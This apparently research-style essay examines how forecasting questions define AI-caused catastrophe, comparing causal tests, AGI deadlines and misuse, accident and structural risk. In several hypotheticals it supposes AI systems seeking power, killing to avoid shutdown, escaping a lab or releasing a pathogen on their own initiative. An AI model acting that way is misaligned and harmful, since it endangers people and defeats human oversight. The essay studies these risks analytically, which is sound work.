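A deadline set five years after AGI depends on how AGI is defined, and people disagree about that. Metaculus has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass a Turing test and several other tests, and another with stricter criteria for a general AI system. The median dates are September 2027 and November 2030, which would put the deadlines at September 2032 and November 2035. If humanity died out in 2034, the answer would be No under the weaker definition, because people were still alive at the deadline, and Yes under the stricter one. An AI system might also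 cause extinction without meeting either definition, and the five-year window would then have no starting date.

The question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, so the full five years after AGI will have passed only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. Under the stricter definition of AGI, forecasters' median arrival date is less than two months before that cutoff, and they give a 25% chance that AGI arrives after October 2036. Their forecast implies a nearly 50% chance that Metaculus would have to extend the question or settle it early.

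The 2% from October 2025 also looks odd beside lbiii's question about AI reducing the population below 5,000 before 2100, which was also at 2% that month. That question covers decades more and does not require literal extinction. If AGI is nearly certain to arrive well before 2100, the two forecasts together imply almost no chance of an AI-caused extinction more than five years after AGI arrives. But different people may have answered the two questions, so the match is weak evidence of what any individual thinks.

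The other forecasts in will_aldred's series need to be read differently, because Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) explains that its questions assume AGI has not caused extinction, unless otherwise indicated. For example, the median forecast of 8.79 billion people alive five years after AGI cannot be evidence that forecasters consider AGI safe, because they were told to leave out extinction caused by AGI.

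FRI's follow-up survey of tournament participants shows how much the definition of the starting event can matter. Participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Hadshar reports a median of 6% among 23 domain experts. A second question replaced AGI with "transformative AI", defined as a year in which world GDP is more than 15% above its previous annual high. The experts' median halved to 3%, while the superforecasters' stayed at 1%. Without any such assumption, the survey's respondents had put AI-caused extinction at 2% (experts) and 0.225% (superforecasters). Those figures are only loosely comparable with the follow-up's, which did not require AI to cause the extinction.

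The survey also repeated each question with a deadline of 2200. Given AGI by 2070, the experts' median rose only from 6% to 7%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to 3%. By the conversion above, the annual risk after 2100 is about 0.01% for experts and 0.02% for superforecasters, so the superforecasters' forecast is the higher one for that century. With the GDP definition, both groups' annual risk is about 0.02%. These rates are calculated from small differences between medians, but on either definition most of the disagreement is about the years before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports the same convergence over a much longer period, with sceptics giving a 30% chance and worried experts 40% to a broader set of severe harms within a thousand years.

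## What does "caused by AI" mean?

Two questions with the same threshold and deadline can still count different disasters, because their causal clauses differ. Suppose an AI system designs a bridge, a human engineer checks and signs the plans, and the bridge collapses, killing enough people to meet the threshold. The Manifold market on $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths lists the collapse of an AI-designed building as an example of a Yes, with no exception for plans that a person has approved. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies its wording from the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, would resolve No, because under its rules the fault lies with any engineer who signs off the work of an AI known to make mistakes. The resolution of Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* would depend on what an official report or a major newspaper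 said about the collapse.

The 27% attribution share is based on a conditional question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, whose criteria define an AI failure-mode as a catastrophe resulting "principally" from the deployment of AI. In early 2025 the median answer was 40%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. By June 2026 the median had fallen to 25%, with 468 forecasters. Some of the spread in the 2025 answers may come from different readings of "principally", though people who expect different futures could also disagree that much.

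| Question | Operative words |
|---|---|
| lbiii, fewer than 5,000 people | would not have occurred, or "extremely unlikely to occur", "but for" substantial AI involvement "within one year prior to the event" |
| McCaslin and colleagues, same outcome | "AI being a proximate cause of such reduction" |
| Metaculus, AI failure-mode | "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)" |
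| Manifold, Carlini question | "the primary cause of the deaths or damage" |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 lives | "a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output" |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | "an AI system behaving unexpectedly" |
| Manifold, rogue AI | "unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators" |
| Manifold, 1 million deaths or $100 billion before 2030 | "directly attributable to AI" |
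| Manifold, blamed for 1,000 deaths | an official report or news article that calls AI "a primary cause" |

### Would it have happened without AI?

Under the but-for test, AI caused a catastrophe if the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. lbiii's question relaxes this a little by also accepting events that would have been "extremely unlikely" without AI. This is sensible because nobody could prove that a catastrophe would have been impossible without AI.

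How unlikely an event looks depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. According to Hadshar, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of near-extinction by 2100 from causes that humans have no part in at 0.0043%. Suppose an asteroid kills nearly everyone after an AI-guided mission fails to deflect it. Judged from today, that disaster is extremely unlikely with or without AI, so a very literal reader might call it AI-caused. The better reading is to assume that the asteroid is still coming and only the AI is absent. If a mission under human control would have failed too, AI did not cause the disaster.

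Anyone imagining what would have happened without AI must also decide what would have replaced it. In the Manifold market with the $1 billion threshold, an AI-led strike that its operators did not intend counts only if it would not have happened with a person directing it. Self-driving cars are a harder case. Suppose a fleet kills 1,000 people in a year, on journeys where human drivers would have killed 3,000. Most of the 1,000 would have lived if people had been driving, because human drivers have different accidents. AI is therefore a but-for cause of most of the individual deaths, even though more people would have died without it.

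Courts have long known that the but-for test fails when two causes act at once. In *In re M.S.* (1995), quoted by the legal-research company Alexi, California's Supreme Court said that the test works well in most situations, but that courts should not use it where either of two causes could have produced the result alone. For example, an AI system might shut down the world's power grids in the same hour that a solar storm strong enough to destroy them arrives, and hundreds of millions of people might die in the following months. Either alone would have done the same damage, so neither passes the but-for test, which seems to leave the deaths without a cause. *Counterfactual Causation* (Bavli, 2018) describes how this paradox has pushed legal standards into "ambiguity and disarray".

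A backup cause creates a similar problem. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, but she obviously broke it. Similarly, a dictator might order an AI system to carry out a massacre and keep an army ready in case the system fails. The AI does all the killing, but the victims would have died anyway, so under the test the AI did not cause their deaths.

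It also matters whether the clause refers to AI in general or to one system. If the backup is a rival company's AI that would have made the same fatal mistake a week later, the catastrophe still would not have happened without AI, so lbiii's question would count it. Neither company's system was necessary, though, so a but-for test on individual systems would not count either as the cause. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* avoids this by picking the developer of the system "most causally responsible for the extinction event", a standard one system can meet even when a dozen contributed almost equally.

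### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Legal theorists developed the *NESS test* partly to handle cases like these. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set". To apply it, list the conditions that actually held before the disaster and call the list A. Then c is a cause of the event E if

there is a set S within A such that S is sufficient for E, but S without c is not.

In the power-grid case, let S contain the AI's shutdown of the grids and society's dependence on electricity. Together they are enough to cause mass death, but dependence on electricity alone is not, so the AI is a cause. The same argument shows that the storm is also a cause. The test also gives the right answer about the dictator. All the conditions for a massacre by the AI were met, but the army needed an order to march before it could kill the victims, and no one gave that order.

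The drawback of the NESS test is that background conditions pass it too. Society's dependence on electricity is also a necessary part of S, and so is the factory that made the AI's chips if the list goes back far enough. None of the clauses in the table uses it.

Courts have tried a vaguer alternative to the but-for test, asking whether the defendant was a "substantial contributing factor" in the harm. In *Doull v. Foster*, a medical malpractice case, a Massachusetts court compared the two and chose the but-for test for most cases. Critics worry that under the substantial-factor test, something can count as a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm.

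Some forecasting questions are open to the same criticism. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) requires only that the attack use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "in some important way". An attack in which criminals had a model write their phishing emails might qualify, even if they could easily have written the emails themselves. The question resolved No at the end of 2024, so its wording was never tested on a hard case.

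### When AI is part of everything

The but-for test is also too broad over long periods if, by 2080, AI does so much routine work that hardly any human disaster would have unfolded the same way without it. Suppose AI systems plan shipping routes, write generals' briefings and select the news voters see. Two countries then go to war, and the collapse of trade starves a tenth of humanity. Without AI, other people would probably have been in office and that war would not have happened. AI would therefore be a cause under a literal but-for test, although most people would call the war an ordinary one.

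The tournament's forecasts suggest that a broader idea of causation could explain at most part of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median for the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 as 9.05% from any cause and 2.13% from AI. If every such catastrophe counted as AI-caused, their AI forecast would rise about fourfold, to 9.05%. That is still below the AI experts' median of 12%, so the two groups must also disagree about what will happen.

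Lawyers deal with the same problem of remote causes by requiring a proximate cause as well as a but-for cause. The law firm Shouse Law gives the example of Abe, whose faulty alarm clock makes him late, so he speeds to work and injures Brittany. She would not have been hurt if the clock had worked, but it would be unfair to make its manufacturer pay. Proximate cause limits responsibility to injuries that were foreseeable, or not too remote, or in which the conduct was a substantial factor.

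McCaslin and colleagues use the legal term "proximate cause", but in law a but-for test like theirs establishes only that something was an actual cause. They exclude remote causes with the word "substantial" and the one-year limit.

### The one-year limit

A fixed time limit is easier to apply than a judgement about remoteness. If terrorists release a virus three years after an AI system designed it, a shorter limit rules out the AI's contribution, and nobody has to argue about whether it was substantial.

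The one-year limit is much less useful for excluding AI that is always present. In the trade war of 2080, AI systems were planning shipping and writing briefings until the first shot was fired, so their involvement falls within the year. Only the word "substantial" could exclude it, and the clause does not define how much involvement is substantial.

It is also unclear when the year ends. An AI system might ruin the world's farmland in 2050 and then break down for good, with famine reducing the population below 5,000 in 2053. If the "event" is the loss of the farmland, AI was involved within the year. If the event is the population falling below 5,000, the AI system had been broken for three years, and the answer is No. McCaslin and colleagues write of the "reduction" in population, which suggests that the event is the whole process, but traders and forecasters who see only the fine print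 about events could reasonably take it to be the moment the population falls below 5,000.

The *Ragnarök* clause has no such limit. It would count the farmland disaster on either reading, and could count the virus if AI was the principal cause. But it excludes catastrophes in which AI was necessary but played a secondary part, and lbiii's question might count those, so neither clause is stricter in every case.

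### The main cause

"Principally" might mean that AI contributed more than any other cause, or that it contributed more than all the others combined. If AI error accounts for 40% of a disaster, bad management for 35% and bad weather for 25%, AI is the principal cause only in the first sense.

Often no such percentages exist. If an AI system cuts the power to a hospital and patients die because the backup generator is broken, the deaths required both faults. Asking what share belongs to the AI is like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A resolver who names a principal cause in such a case is usually deciding which fault was more unusual or more blameworthy.

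Carlini makes that choice openly, suggesting that the primary cause could be whoever is "legally (or morally) at fault". The legal test does not work very well, since an AI system cannot be sued. The law often holds people responsible for harm done by an animal or machine they own, even if they did little to cause it, so the party legally at fault would nearly always be a person or a company. The moral test is more useful, and presumably settles the bridge example.

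However, Carlini's rule makes the count of AI-caused deaths depend on how people organise their work. If a government required an engineer to sign every AI-generated design, and the engineers signed without reading, just as many bridges would collapse, but the deaths would no longer count as AI-caused. Anyone using the forecast to judge whether human oversight makes AI safer would be misled.

The Manifold market on blame is less strict, because AI need only be "a" primary cause and humans may share responsibility. But AI must be part of the operational chain, either by controlling a vehicle, device or weapon, or by giving a specific instruction that people follow, such as "safe to proceed". A recommendation algorithm that gradually worsens millions of people's mental health would not count unless an investigation tied a specific number of deaths mainly to that system. This rule excludes the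 diffuse effects that make the but-for test so broad, but it could also exclude a real catastrophe if the harm were spread thinly enough.

### What the AI itself did

Other clauses depend on the AI's own behaviour. The Manifold market with the $1 billion threshold requires that the harm follow directly from the AI's "decisions, actions or output" and that it would not have been possible without the AI. If a person tells an AI system to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it, the event counts. It doesn't count if the person does the planning and uses the AI as a research assistant. The market's author would resolve N/A for cases of deepfakes and AI-written libel that fall somewhere in between.

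Metaculus' malfunction questions are much narrower. The AI must behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that someone ordered does not count, however little planning the person did. A disaster that results from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system, does not count either. The Manifold market on rogue AI goes further and excludes any incident in which the operators "were aware of the risks but ignored them".

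Read literally, that last rule excludes deaths caused by an AI system whose operators knew about the risk. Suppose a company reports a 10% chance that its new system will try to seize power, releases it anyway, and the system kills millions of people. Those deaths would not count. If a less careful company had released the same system without ever looking for the danger, the market would resolve Yes. The market's background section cites warnings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, about the catastrophe that the market is meant to cover. The author probably meant to exclude reckless misuse, not the standard scenario of misaligned AI.

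The word "unexpected" also reverses the legal idea of proximate cause. In tort law, foreseeable harm is more likely to count, while in these questions it is less likely to. (A court would be judging the company, and the forecasting question is about the machine, so both rules can make sense on their own terms.)

The causation clause in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which covers incidents causing more than $100 million in damages in 2026, is looser than it sounds. The damage must be directly attributable to the system's "uncontrolled behaviour", but loss of control includes operating "in ways not intended by its developers", which describes almost every software fault. According to the description, an AI wrote the text. The market probability was 25%.

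An AI system could also cause a disaster by doing nothing. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* includes scenarios in which an advanced AI halts because of a technical glitch. If the world depended on it for food and power, the harm could be severe. The failure would be unexpected, but hard to call a consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output.

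Joe Carlsmith's estimate, which Hadshar lists beside the tournament's forecasts, traces the cause further back, to the system's goals. It multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

- 65% that building advanced, planning, strategically aware systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070.
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
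- 40% that systems which would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would.
- 65% that some deployed systems do seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing perhaps over $1 trillion of damage, "because of problems with their objectives".

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. This figure excludes terrorist attacks that use an obedient AI system and accidents in which a system with harmless goals makes a mistake.

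The tournament's headline question was whether AI "will cause" near-extinction, with details on a separate page. The arguments Hadshar collects suggest that many participants were thinking about AI systems acting on their own. Teams debated whether an AI would have ill intent, would kill people to avoid being shut down, or might use up resources that humans need. An AI's motives matter much less if a human gives the order. But the teams also listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons as possible mechanisms, and an AI could use those either on its own or on human orders.

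Two Manifold markets give a hint of how much this choice matters. The market on blame gives a 73% chance of at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. Scrooge mcduck's market gave a 60% chance of the same toll before 2040, though the later deadline should make its figure higher. In his markets for 2029, the AI must act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and deaths do not count if it was following an authorised person's orders. If his 2040 markets have the same rule, that could explain the lower figure, since it would exclude most deaths from AI weapons that work as intended. One trader in the market on blame bought Yes because of such weapons, citing their use in Ukraine. But the market on blame had only six traders, so the gap could easily be noise.

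### Which tests are stricter?

Every but-for cause is also a NESS cause. If a disaster would not have happened without AI, take S to be everything that actually happened beforehand. That set was sufficient, because the disaster occurred, and it would not have been sufficient without the AI. The reverse is false, as the power-grid case shows. Something must also have been involved to be a NESS cause, so the order from loose to strict begins:

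any involvement → NESS → but-for → but-for within one year

The forecasts should follow the same order if the questions are otherwise identical. Requiring direct causation also makes a but-for test stricter. The relaxed but-for test in lbiii's question is hard to place in this order, because "extremely unlikely" includes some events that might have happened anyway.

The remaining tests cannot be placed on one scale, because each pair disagrees in both directions. This is how they handle four of the imaginary disasters, assuming in the first that nobody told the AI to attack the grids:

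| Disaster | But-for | NESS | Principal cause | AI's own decision | Unexpected by operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts down power grids as a solar storm hits | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| AI carries out a dictator's massacre, with an army in reserve | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Company ignores its own warning and its AI kills millions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trade war in a world that runs on AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

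AI passes the but-for test in the trade war but is not the principal cause. If the dictator's AI did all the killing on its own initiative while the army stood ready to do it, AI would be the principal cause but would fail the but-for test. A principal cause can also be expected, as in the case of the company that ignored its warning. An unexpected fault can be a minor cause, for example if a navigation error delayed a few relief ships during a famine.

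Blame differs from all of these because it depends on what people write. A newspaper might blame AI for a disaster that a tired operator caused, or investigators might never find the AI system that was responsible. A forecast about blame can therefore be higher or lower than a forecast about any kind of causation.

### What counts as AI?

All of these tests also depend on which systems count as AI. The market on blame sets no minimum level of ability and covers any "deployed AI system", including those in transport, healthcare and weapons, so a simple image classifier that guides a missile could qualify. The Manifold market with the $1 billion threshold requires a "sufficiently advanced AI model" and excludes traditional software bugs and simple narrow-purpose models, such as those for speech recognition. An AI pilot that crashed an airliner and killed 300 people would count, but a speech-recognition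 program that misheard an air traffic controller and caused two airliners to collide apparently would not, even if it was built in much the same way as a chatbot.

The word "deployed" might also exclude an AI that escaped from a laboratory during a test, before anyone had released it. The market on blame defines the word to mean that people use the system in the real world, and the *Ragnarök* clause also refers to deployment. Excluding such an escape would be strange, since it is one of the more obvious ways to lose control of a new system. A lenient resolver could count the escape itself as deployment.

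Other questions restrict the type of AI. Metaculus' cyberattack question required large language models, so a worm using another kind of machine learning would not have counted. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* requires "agentic" deaths, with the counting method to be decided later. One commenter asked whether a hundred fatal errors by medical AI would be enough, or whether an AI would have to do something like blow up an office building. At the narrow end, Hadshar quotes a 5% estimate from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two researchers on global risks, that "superintelligent AI" will kill a billion people by 2100. That estimate does not cover a catastrophe caused by badly designed military drones, even if it killed a billion people.

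The ordinary meaning of "AI" may also change before a long-range question resolves. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, complained that people stop calling a technique AI as soon as it works. If that continues, the systems that run power grids in 2090 may just be called software. A resolver would then exclude them under the everyday usage of 2090 but include them under the usage of the year the question was written.

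A broad definition of AI also makes the but-for test easier to meet. The world without superintelligent systems would be much as it is today. But if AI includes every system that learns from data, removing it from history would also remove web search, spam filters, fraud detection and much of modern logistics. It would then be hard to name a large human disaster that would still happen in the same way.

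## Do AI-enabled bioweapons and AI-triggered nuclear wars count?

Terrorists might release a virus they made with a chatbot's help, or an AI system might release one without being told to. Some forecasting questions would count only the AI system's attack, even if both killed the same number of people. The terrorists' attack would be *AI-enabled harm*, which people intend and carry out with the help of AI. The AI system's attack would be *AI-initiated harm*, which results from an AI system's own decisions or malfunction, without an order from any authorised person. Either kind can involve pathogens or nuclear weapons.

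### Six cases

The table applies five causal clauses to six hypothetical disasters. It assumes that each disaster meets the question's threshold and deadline, and that AI's contribution came within a year of the deaths. "Unsettled" means the wording leaves the answer open. The last column covers the Manifold market on one million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030.

| Disaster | lbiii, but-for test | Metaculus, AI failure-mode | Metaculus, AI malfunction | scrooge mcduck, before 2029 | Manifold, $100 billion |
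|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group uses a chatbot to make a pathogen it could not have made alone | Yes | Unsettled | No | Unsettled | Yes |
| AI speeds up a state's bioweapons programme by a year | Unsettled | No | No | No | Unsettled |
| An AI releases a pathogen on its own | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI warning system reports a false attack and leaders launch | Yes | Unsettled | Yes | Unsettled | Probably yes |
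| AI-driven rivalry leads to a nuclear war that people start | Probably no | No | No | No | Probably no |
| Autonomous weapons kill at scale under orders | Unsettled | Unsettled | No | No | Yes |

Only the AI that acts alone counts everywhere, and even then Metaculus' malfunction questions would exclude it if its operators had been negligent.

The chatbot is a but-for cause of the deaths because the group could not have made the pathogen without it. It is harder to decide whether the deaths resulted "principally" from AI, since the group chose to kill but needed the chatbot to do it. It is also unclear whether Scrooge McDuck's exclusion for authorised orders covers those given by a terrorist with a paid subscription.

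The but-for test is unclear when AI only makes an attack happen sooner. Suppose the state programme would have released the same pathogen without AI, but twelve months later. lbiii's clause does not specify whether the later attack would have been the same event. In most years the sensible answer is that it would, so AI was not a cause. But if AI moved the attack from 2100 to 2099, the deaths would fall before the question's deadline only because of AI, and the answer could change to Yes.

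A false alarm from an AI warning system can start a nuclear war only if leaders believe it and order a launch. Under the but-for test, AI still counts as a cause of that war unless an older system would have raised the same false alarm. Warning systems made mistakes long before modern AI, as when a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles in 1983. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project on nuclear risk in 2022, professional forecasters judged an accident or false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation.

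The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's nuclear question includes a shortcut for its but-for test, which is to imagine that the nuclear weapons had unexpectedly failed and ask whether the disaster would still have been about as likely. This also works for the chatbot, because the group would make no progress if the chatbot failed. But the shortcut gives no clear answer for the warning system, which caused the war by failing. A resolver could imagine that the system had worked correctly, which would have prevented the war, or that an older system had been used instead, which might have made the same mistake.

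Rivalry is the hardest case because AI may raise the chance of war without visibly causing the one that happens. In an invented example, the chance of nuclear war this century is 10% without advanced AI and 20% with it. If AI only ever adds wars and never prevents one, it made the difference in half the futures that contain a war:

(0.20 − 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.5

If AI raised the risk of a nuclear war from 10% to 20% and a war then happened, nobody could tell from the war itself whether it would have happened without AI. A resolver who cannot show that the war depended on AI must ask whether it would have been "extremely unlikely" without AI, and 10% is too high for that. The question would probably resolve No even though AI had doubled the risk.

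Autonomous weapons that kill under orders do what their commanders want, so clauses about malfunction or poor judgement exclude them. The $100 billion market includes the use of AI in conflict. Under the but-for test, these killings count only if the commanders could not have carried them out without AI. That excludes killings an army could have carried out with artillery, but includes those ordered by a dictator whose soldiers would have refused.

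### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Researchers often divide the dangers of AI into *misuse*, in which people use it unethically, and *accidents*, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out *structural risk*, in which a technology makes harm more likely by changing people's circumstances and incentives. This can happen even when the technology works perfectly and nobody misuses it.

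Their historical example is the railway. On one prominent account of the First World War, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so each government had to mobilise quickly and completely or risk being too late. The trains ran as intended, but they may have made the war more likely and larger. Historians still debate how much they mattered. If someone in 1900 had asked whether railways would cause ten million deaths, a clause requiring a malfunction would have excluded the war, and the word "principally" would almost certainly have excluded it too.

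The nuclear version depends on deterrence. A state is less likely to attack a nuclear power that could retaliate, so each side wants missiles and submarines that can survive a first strike. AI might make these weapons easier to find by improving data collection and analysis. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that the fighting might not involve AI, though AI would have raised the risk of war.

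The three classes also differ in what would have prevented the harm. Changing one malicious person's motives or access might have been enough to prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer might have prevented an accident. With structural risk, changing one person's behaviour would often leave the danger about as high as before, as would removing one of a dozen AI systems that help to track submarines.

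Of the six cases, the chatbot and the state programme are misuse, the false alarm and the AI acting alone are accidents, and the rivalry is structural. Autonomous weapons are harder to place. Using them to massacre civilians is clearly misuse, but competition may be why an army has them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US defence official Bob Work, who expected the US to adopt such weapons only if adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed.

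Metaculus' malfunction questions and scrooge mcduck's markets favour accidents. The $100 billion market covers both accidents and misuse. Metaculus' question on an AI failure-mode has a title that also suggests accidents, but its definition mentions only the deployment of AI, so some misuse could count. lbiii's but-for test does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it applies equally to misuse and accidents. None of the five clauses suits structural risk well, because they require a direct, principal or recent contribution, and structural causes tend to be indirect and slow.

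The line between accident and misuse is unclear when someone was careless. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The chief executive was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit at the time. Most people would call this an AI accident, but if the same decision killed thousands, Metaculus' malfunction questions would probably not count the deaths, because the engineers had been negligent.

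A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places unintended harm from negligence between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He would use "structural" for cases where no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By that definition the Uber crash is an accident, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the crash to show how competition leads to accidents.

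*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* acknowledges that structural risk overlaps with accident and misuse. It considers using the term only for risks in which structural causes are especially important, but warns that the category's boundaries would then be vague. The word "principally" creates the same problem in a forecasting question. It seems better to ask separately whether anyone intended the harm, whether the system worked as designed and whether competition made the disaster more likely, since all three answers could be yes.

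### Two Manifold markets that treat orders differently

Two Manifold markets look suitable for estimating how much misuse adds to a forecast. Scrooge mcduck's market on 100,000 deaths before 2029 has the exclusion for authorised orders, while the $100 billion market also counts disasters in which people misuse AI or use it to fight. In early 2025 the $100 billion market stood at 32%, higher than scrooge mcduck's, although its death threshold was ten times as high.

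*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, which compares questions on Manifold and Metaculus, suggests that the price is probably higher because the market includes misuse and financial damage. This explanation is reasonable, but the prices cannot show how much each contributes. A cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion of property and killed nobody would count only in the market that includes financial damage. That market also runs a year longer, which should raise its price a little.

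The higher death threshold has the opposite effect, lowering the price, though perhaps not by much. In scrooge mcduck's markets for 2040, raising the threshold from 100,000 deaths to one million lowered the price only from 29% to 25%. If the threshold made as little difference to traders for 2029, even a small effect from misuse, money or the extra year could reverse the order of the two prices.

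Questions may also differ on whether stock-market losses count. The prediction market with a $100 billion threshold does not explicitly exclude them, and technology shares lost about ten times that amount after DeepSeek's success. Traders evidently did not expect that loss to count, or the prediction market's price would have been close to 100%. But some may have thought a future crash could count if an AI trading system started it.

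Either event could also happen without the other. An AI that killed 200,000 people on its own and did little other damage would count only in scrooge mcduck's market, while an AI-designed weapon that killed two million people under orders would count only in the other. So neither market has to have the higher price, and the gap between the prices doesn't measure misuse. Measuring misuse would take two markets with the same death threshold, deadline and rules on damage, only one of which excluded killings done under orders.

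### AI in nuclear command

Some questions cover earlier events that might lead to these disasters. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, which the Institute for Security and Technology produced with Metaculus, includes a question on whether, before 2028, the United States or China will have integrated an artificial neural network into its nuclear command, control and communications (the systems used to detect attacks and control nuclear weapons). The answer will depend on public information available in 2038. The ten-year wait presumably allows for military secrecy, but the answer could still be No simply because a system remained secret.

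The question could resolve Yes because of a network that schedules repairs to radio equipment or one that advises a president on whether an attack is real. Only the second use could lead to a war like the one in the table. A No would be equally limited evidence about structural risk, because AI that finds submarines can threaten deterrence without being connected to anyone's command system.

McCaslin and colleagues include control of weapons in a broader question about AI systems that seek power. The question resolves Yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it shows behaviour such as seizing weapons, controlling financial accounts, manipulating people or hacking. An AI that broke into a nuclear command system could qualify, but one that a government put there would not unless it then began to seek power. A system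 that only stole money could also produce a Yes, so the answer would provide little information about weapons in particular.

The superforecasters in that study expected the power-seeking question to remove an average of only 1.59% of their uncertainty about AI-caused extinction. They expected a question about whether extinction-level pathogens would be feasible by 2030 to remove an average of 1.37%.

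### Seven causes that add up to more than 100%

The *Ragnarök* series on Metaculus has seven separate questions about what would cause a global catastrophe. A war that began with an AI system's false alarm might belong under AI or nuclear war, and an AI-designed virus might belong under AI or biotechnology.

If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, a consistent forecaster's seven answers would add up to 100%. The community's medians add up to more than 100%, both in an old, undated snapshot and in figures from 2025.

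| Cause | Old snapshot | 2025 | Forecasters in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure-mode | 34% | 28% | 434 |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 22% | 272 |
| Biotechnology or engineered organisms | 27% | 22.8% | 225 |
| Other risks | 21% | 20.6% | 33 |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 9% | 77 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 10% | 283 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% | 183 |
| Sum | 132% | 114.4% | |

The 2025 figures come from different months, but that hardly matters because the Metaculus AI median was 28% in both August and November, and the nuclear median moved by only a point between two readings that year. Using Metaculus's June 2026 AI median of 25% would reduce the sum to about 111% if nothing else changed.

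Using medians does not explain the excess either. If the same people answered all seven questions consistently, their mean answers would add up to 100%, but their medians might not. The means are therefore a better test, and they look less consistent than the medians. In October 2024, Metaculus showed a mean of 40.2% for AI, five points above the median. Its mean was 29.4% for biotechnology that December and 30.3% for nuclear war in an older reading. These three means add up to 99.9%, which leaves almost nothing for the other four causes.

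Climate change adds at least 13 percentage points to that total. In August 2025, its median forecast on Metaculus was 10%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 2% to 40%. If everyone in each quarter of the crowd gave the lowest forecast consistent with those figures, the mean would be (0 + 2 + 10 + 40) / 4, or 13%. That brings the total for the four causes to about 113%, although the forecasts come from different dates.

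Double counting could explain some of the excess. If each catastrophe can have one or two causes, a sum of 114.4% implies that forecasters expect about one catastrophe in seven to count twice. The sum in the old snapshot would imply nearly one in three. AI has become part of far more work since then, so the excess should probably have grown if shared causes were the main explanation.

Another kind of double counting needs no shared causes. A comment on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, points out that a nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both be catastrophes. To see how much this might add, take the 35% chance of any catastrophe from Tamay's question and treat the seven risks as independent. By the hazard formula, their combined hazard is −ln(0.65), or 0.43. Dividing that among the causes in proportion to the 2025 medians,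 and turning each part back into a probability, gives seven probabilities that add up to 41.4%. Then

0.414 / 0.35 ≈ 1.18

So the shares would add up to 118%, more than they did in 2025. This explanation works only if the first catastrophe doesn't settle all seven questions and a later one can still resolve a question to Yes.

The medians may also add up to more than 100% because different groups of people answered each question. Only 33 people had answered the question on "other risks", against 434 for AI. The other six medians in 2025 add up to 93.8%, so the excess would disappear if the median for "other risks" had been 6% instead of 20.6%. In the old snapshot, however, the other six add up to 111%, so the small group that answered the "other risks" question can't explain all of the excess there.

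Metaculus has also combined these forecasts by giving more weight to people with good track records. When *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* first used these weighted forecasts, the named causes added up to about a 14% chance of catastrophe by 2100. A reply to a reader's question reported that the weighted forecast for a catastrophe of any kind was higher, so the named shares added up to less than 100%, even though the questions were the same. This suggests that the excess comes more from who answers and how carefully than from overlapping definitions. The evidence is only moderate, because Metaculus' weighting formula is not public and also adjusts the probabilities for past over- or underconfidence.

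Answers to the follow-up questions hint at what forecasters mean by an AI catastrophe. Forecasters put the chance that such a catastrophe would reduce the population by at least 95% at 30%, compared with 8% for a biological catastrophe and 5% for a nuclear one on Metaculus. If most of the AI catastrophes they imagined were nuclear wars or pandemics involving AI, the figure for AI should probably be closer to 5% or 8%. Many forecasters seem to have been thinking of something deadlier, and may have counted AI-triggered nuclear wars under the nuclear question instead.

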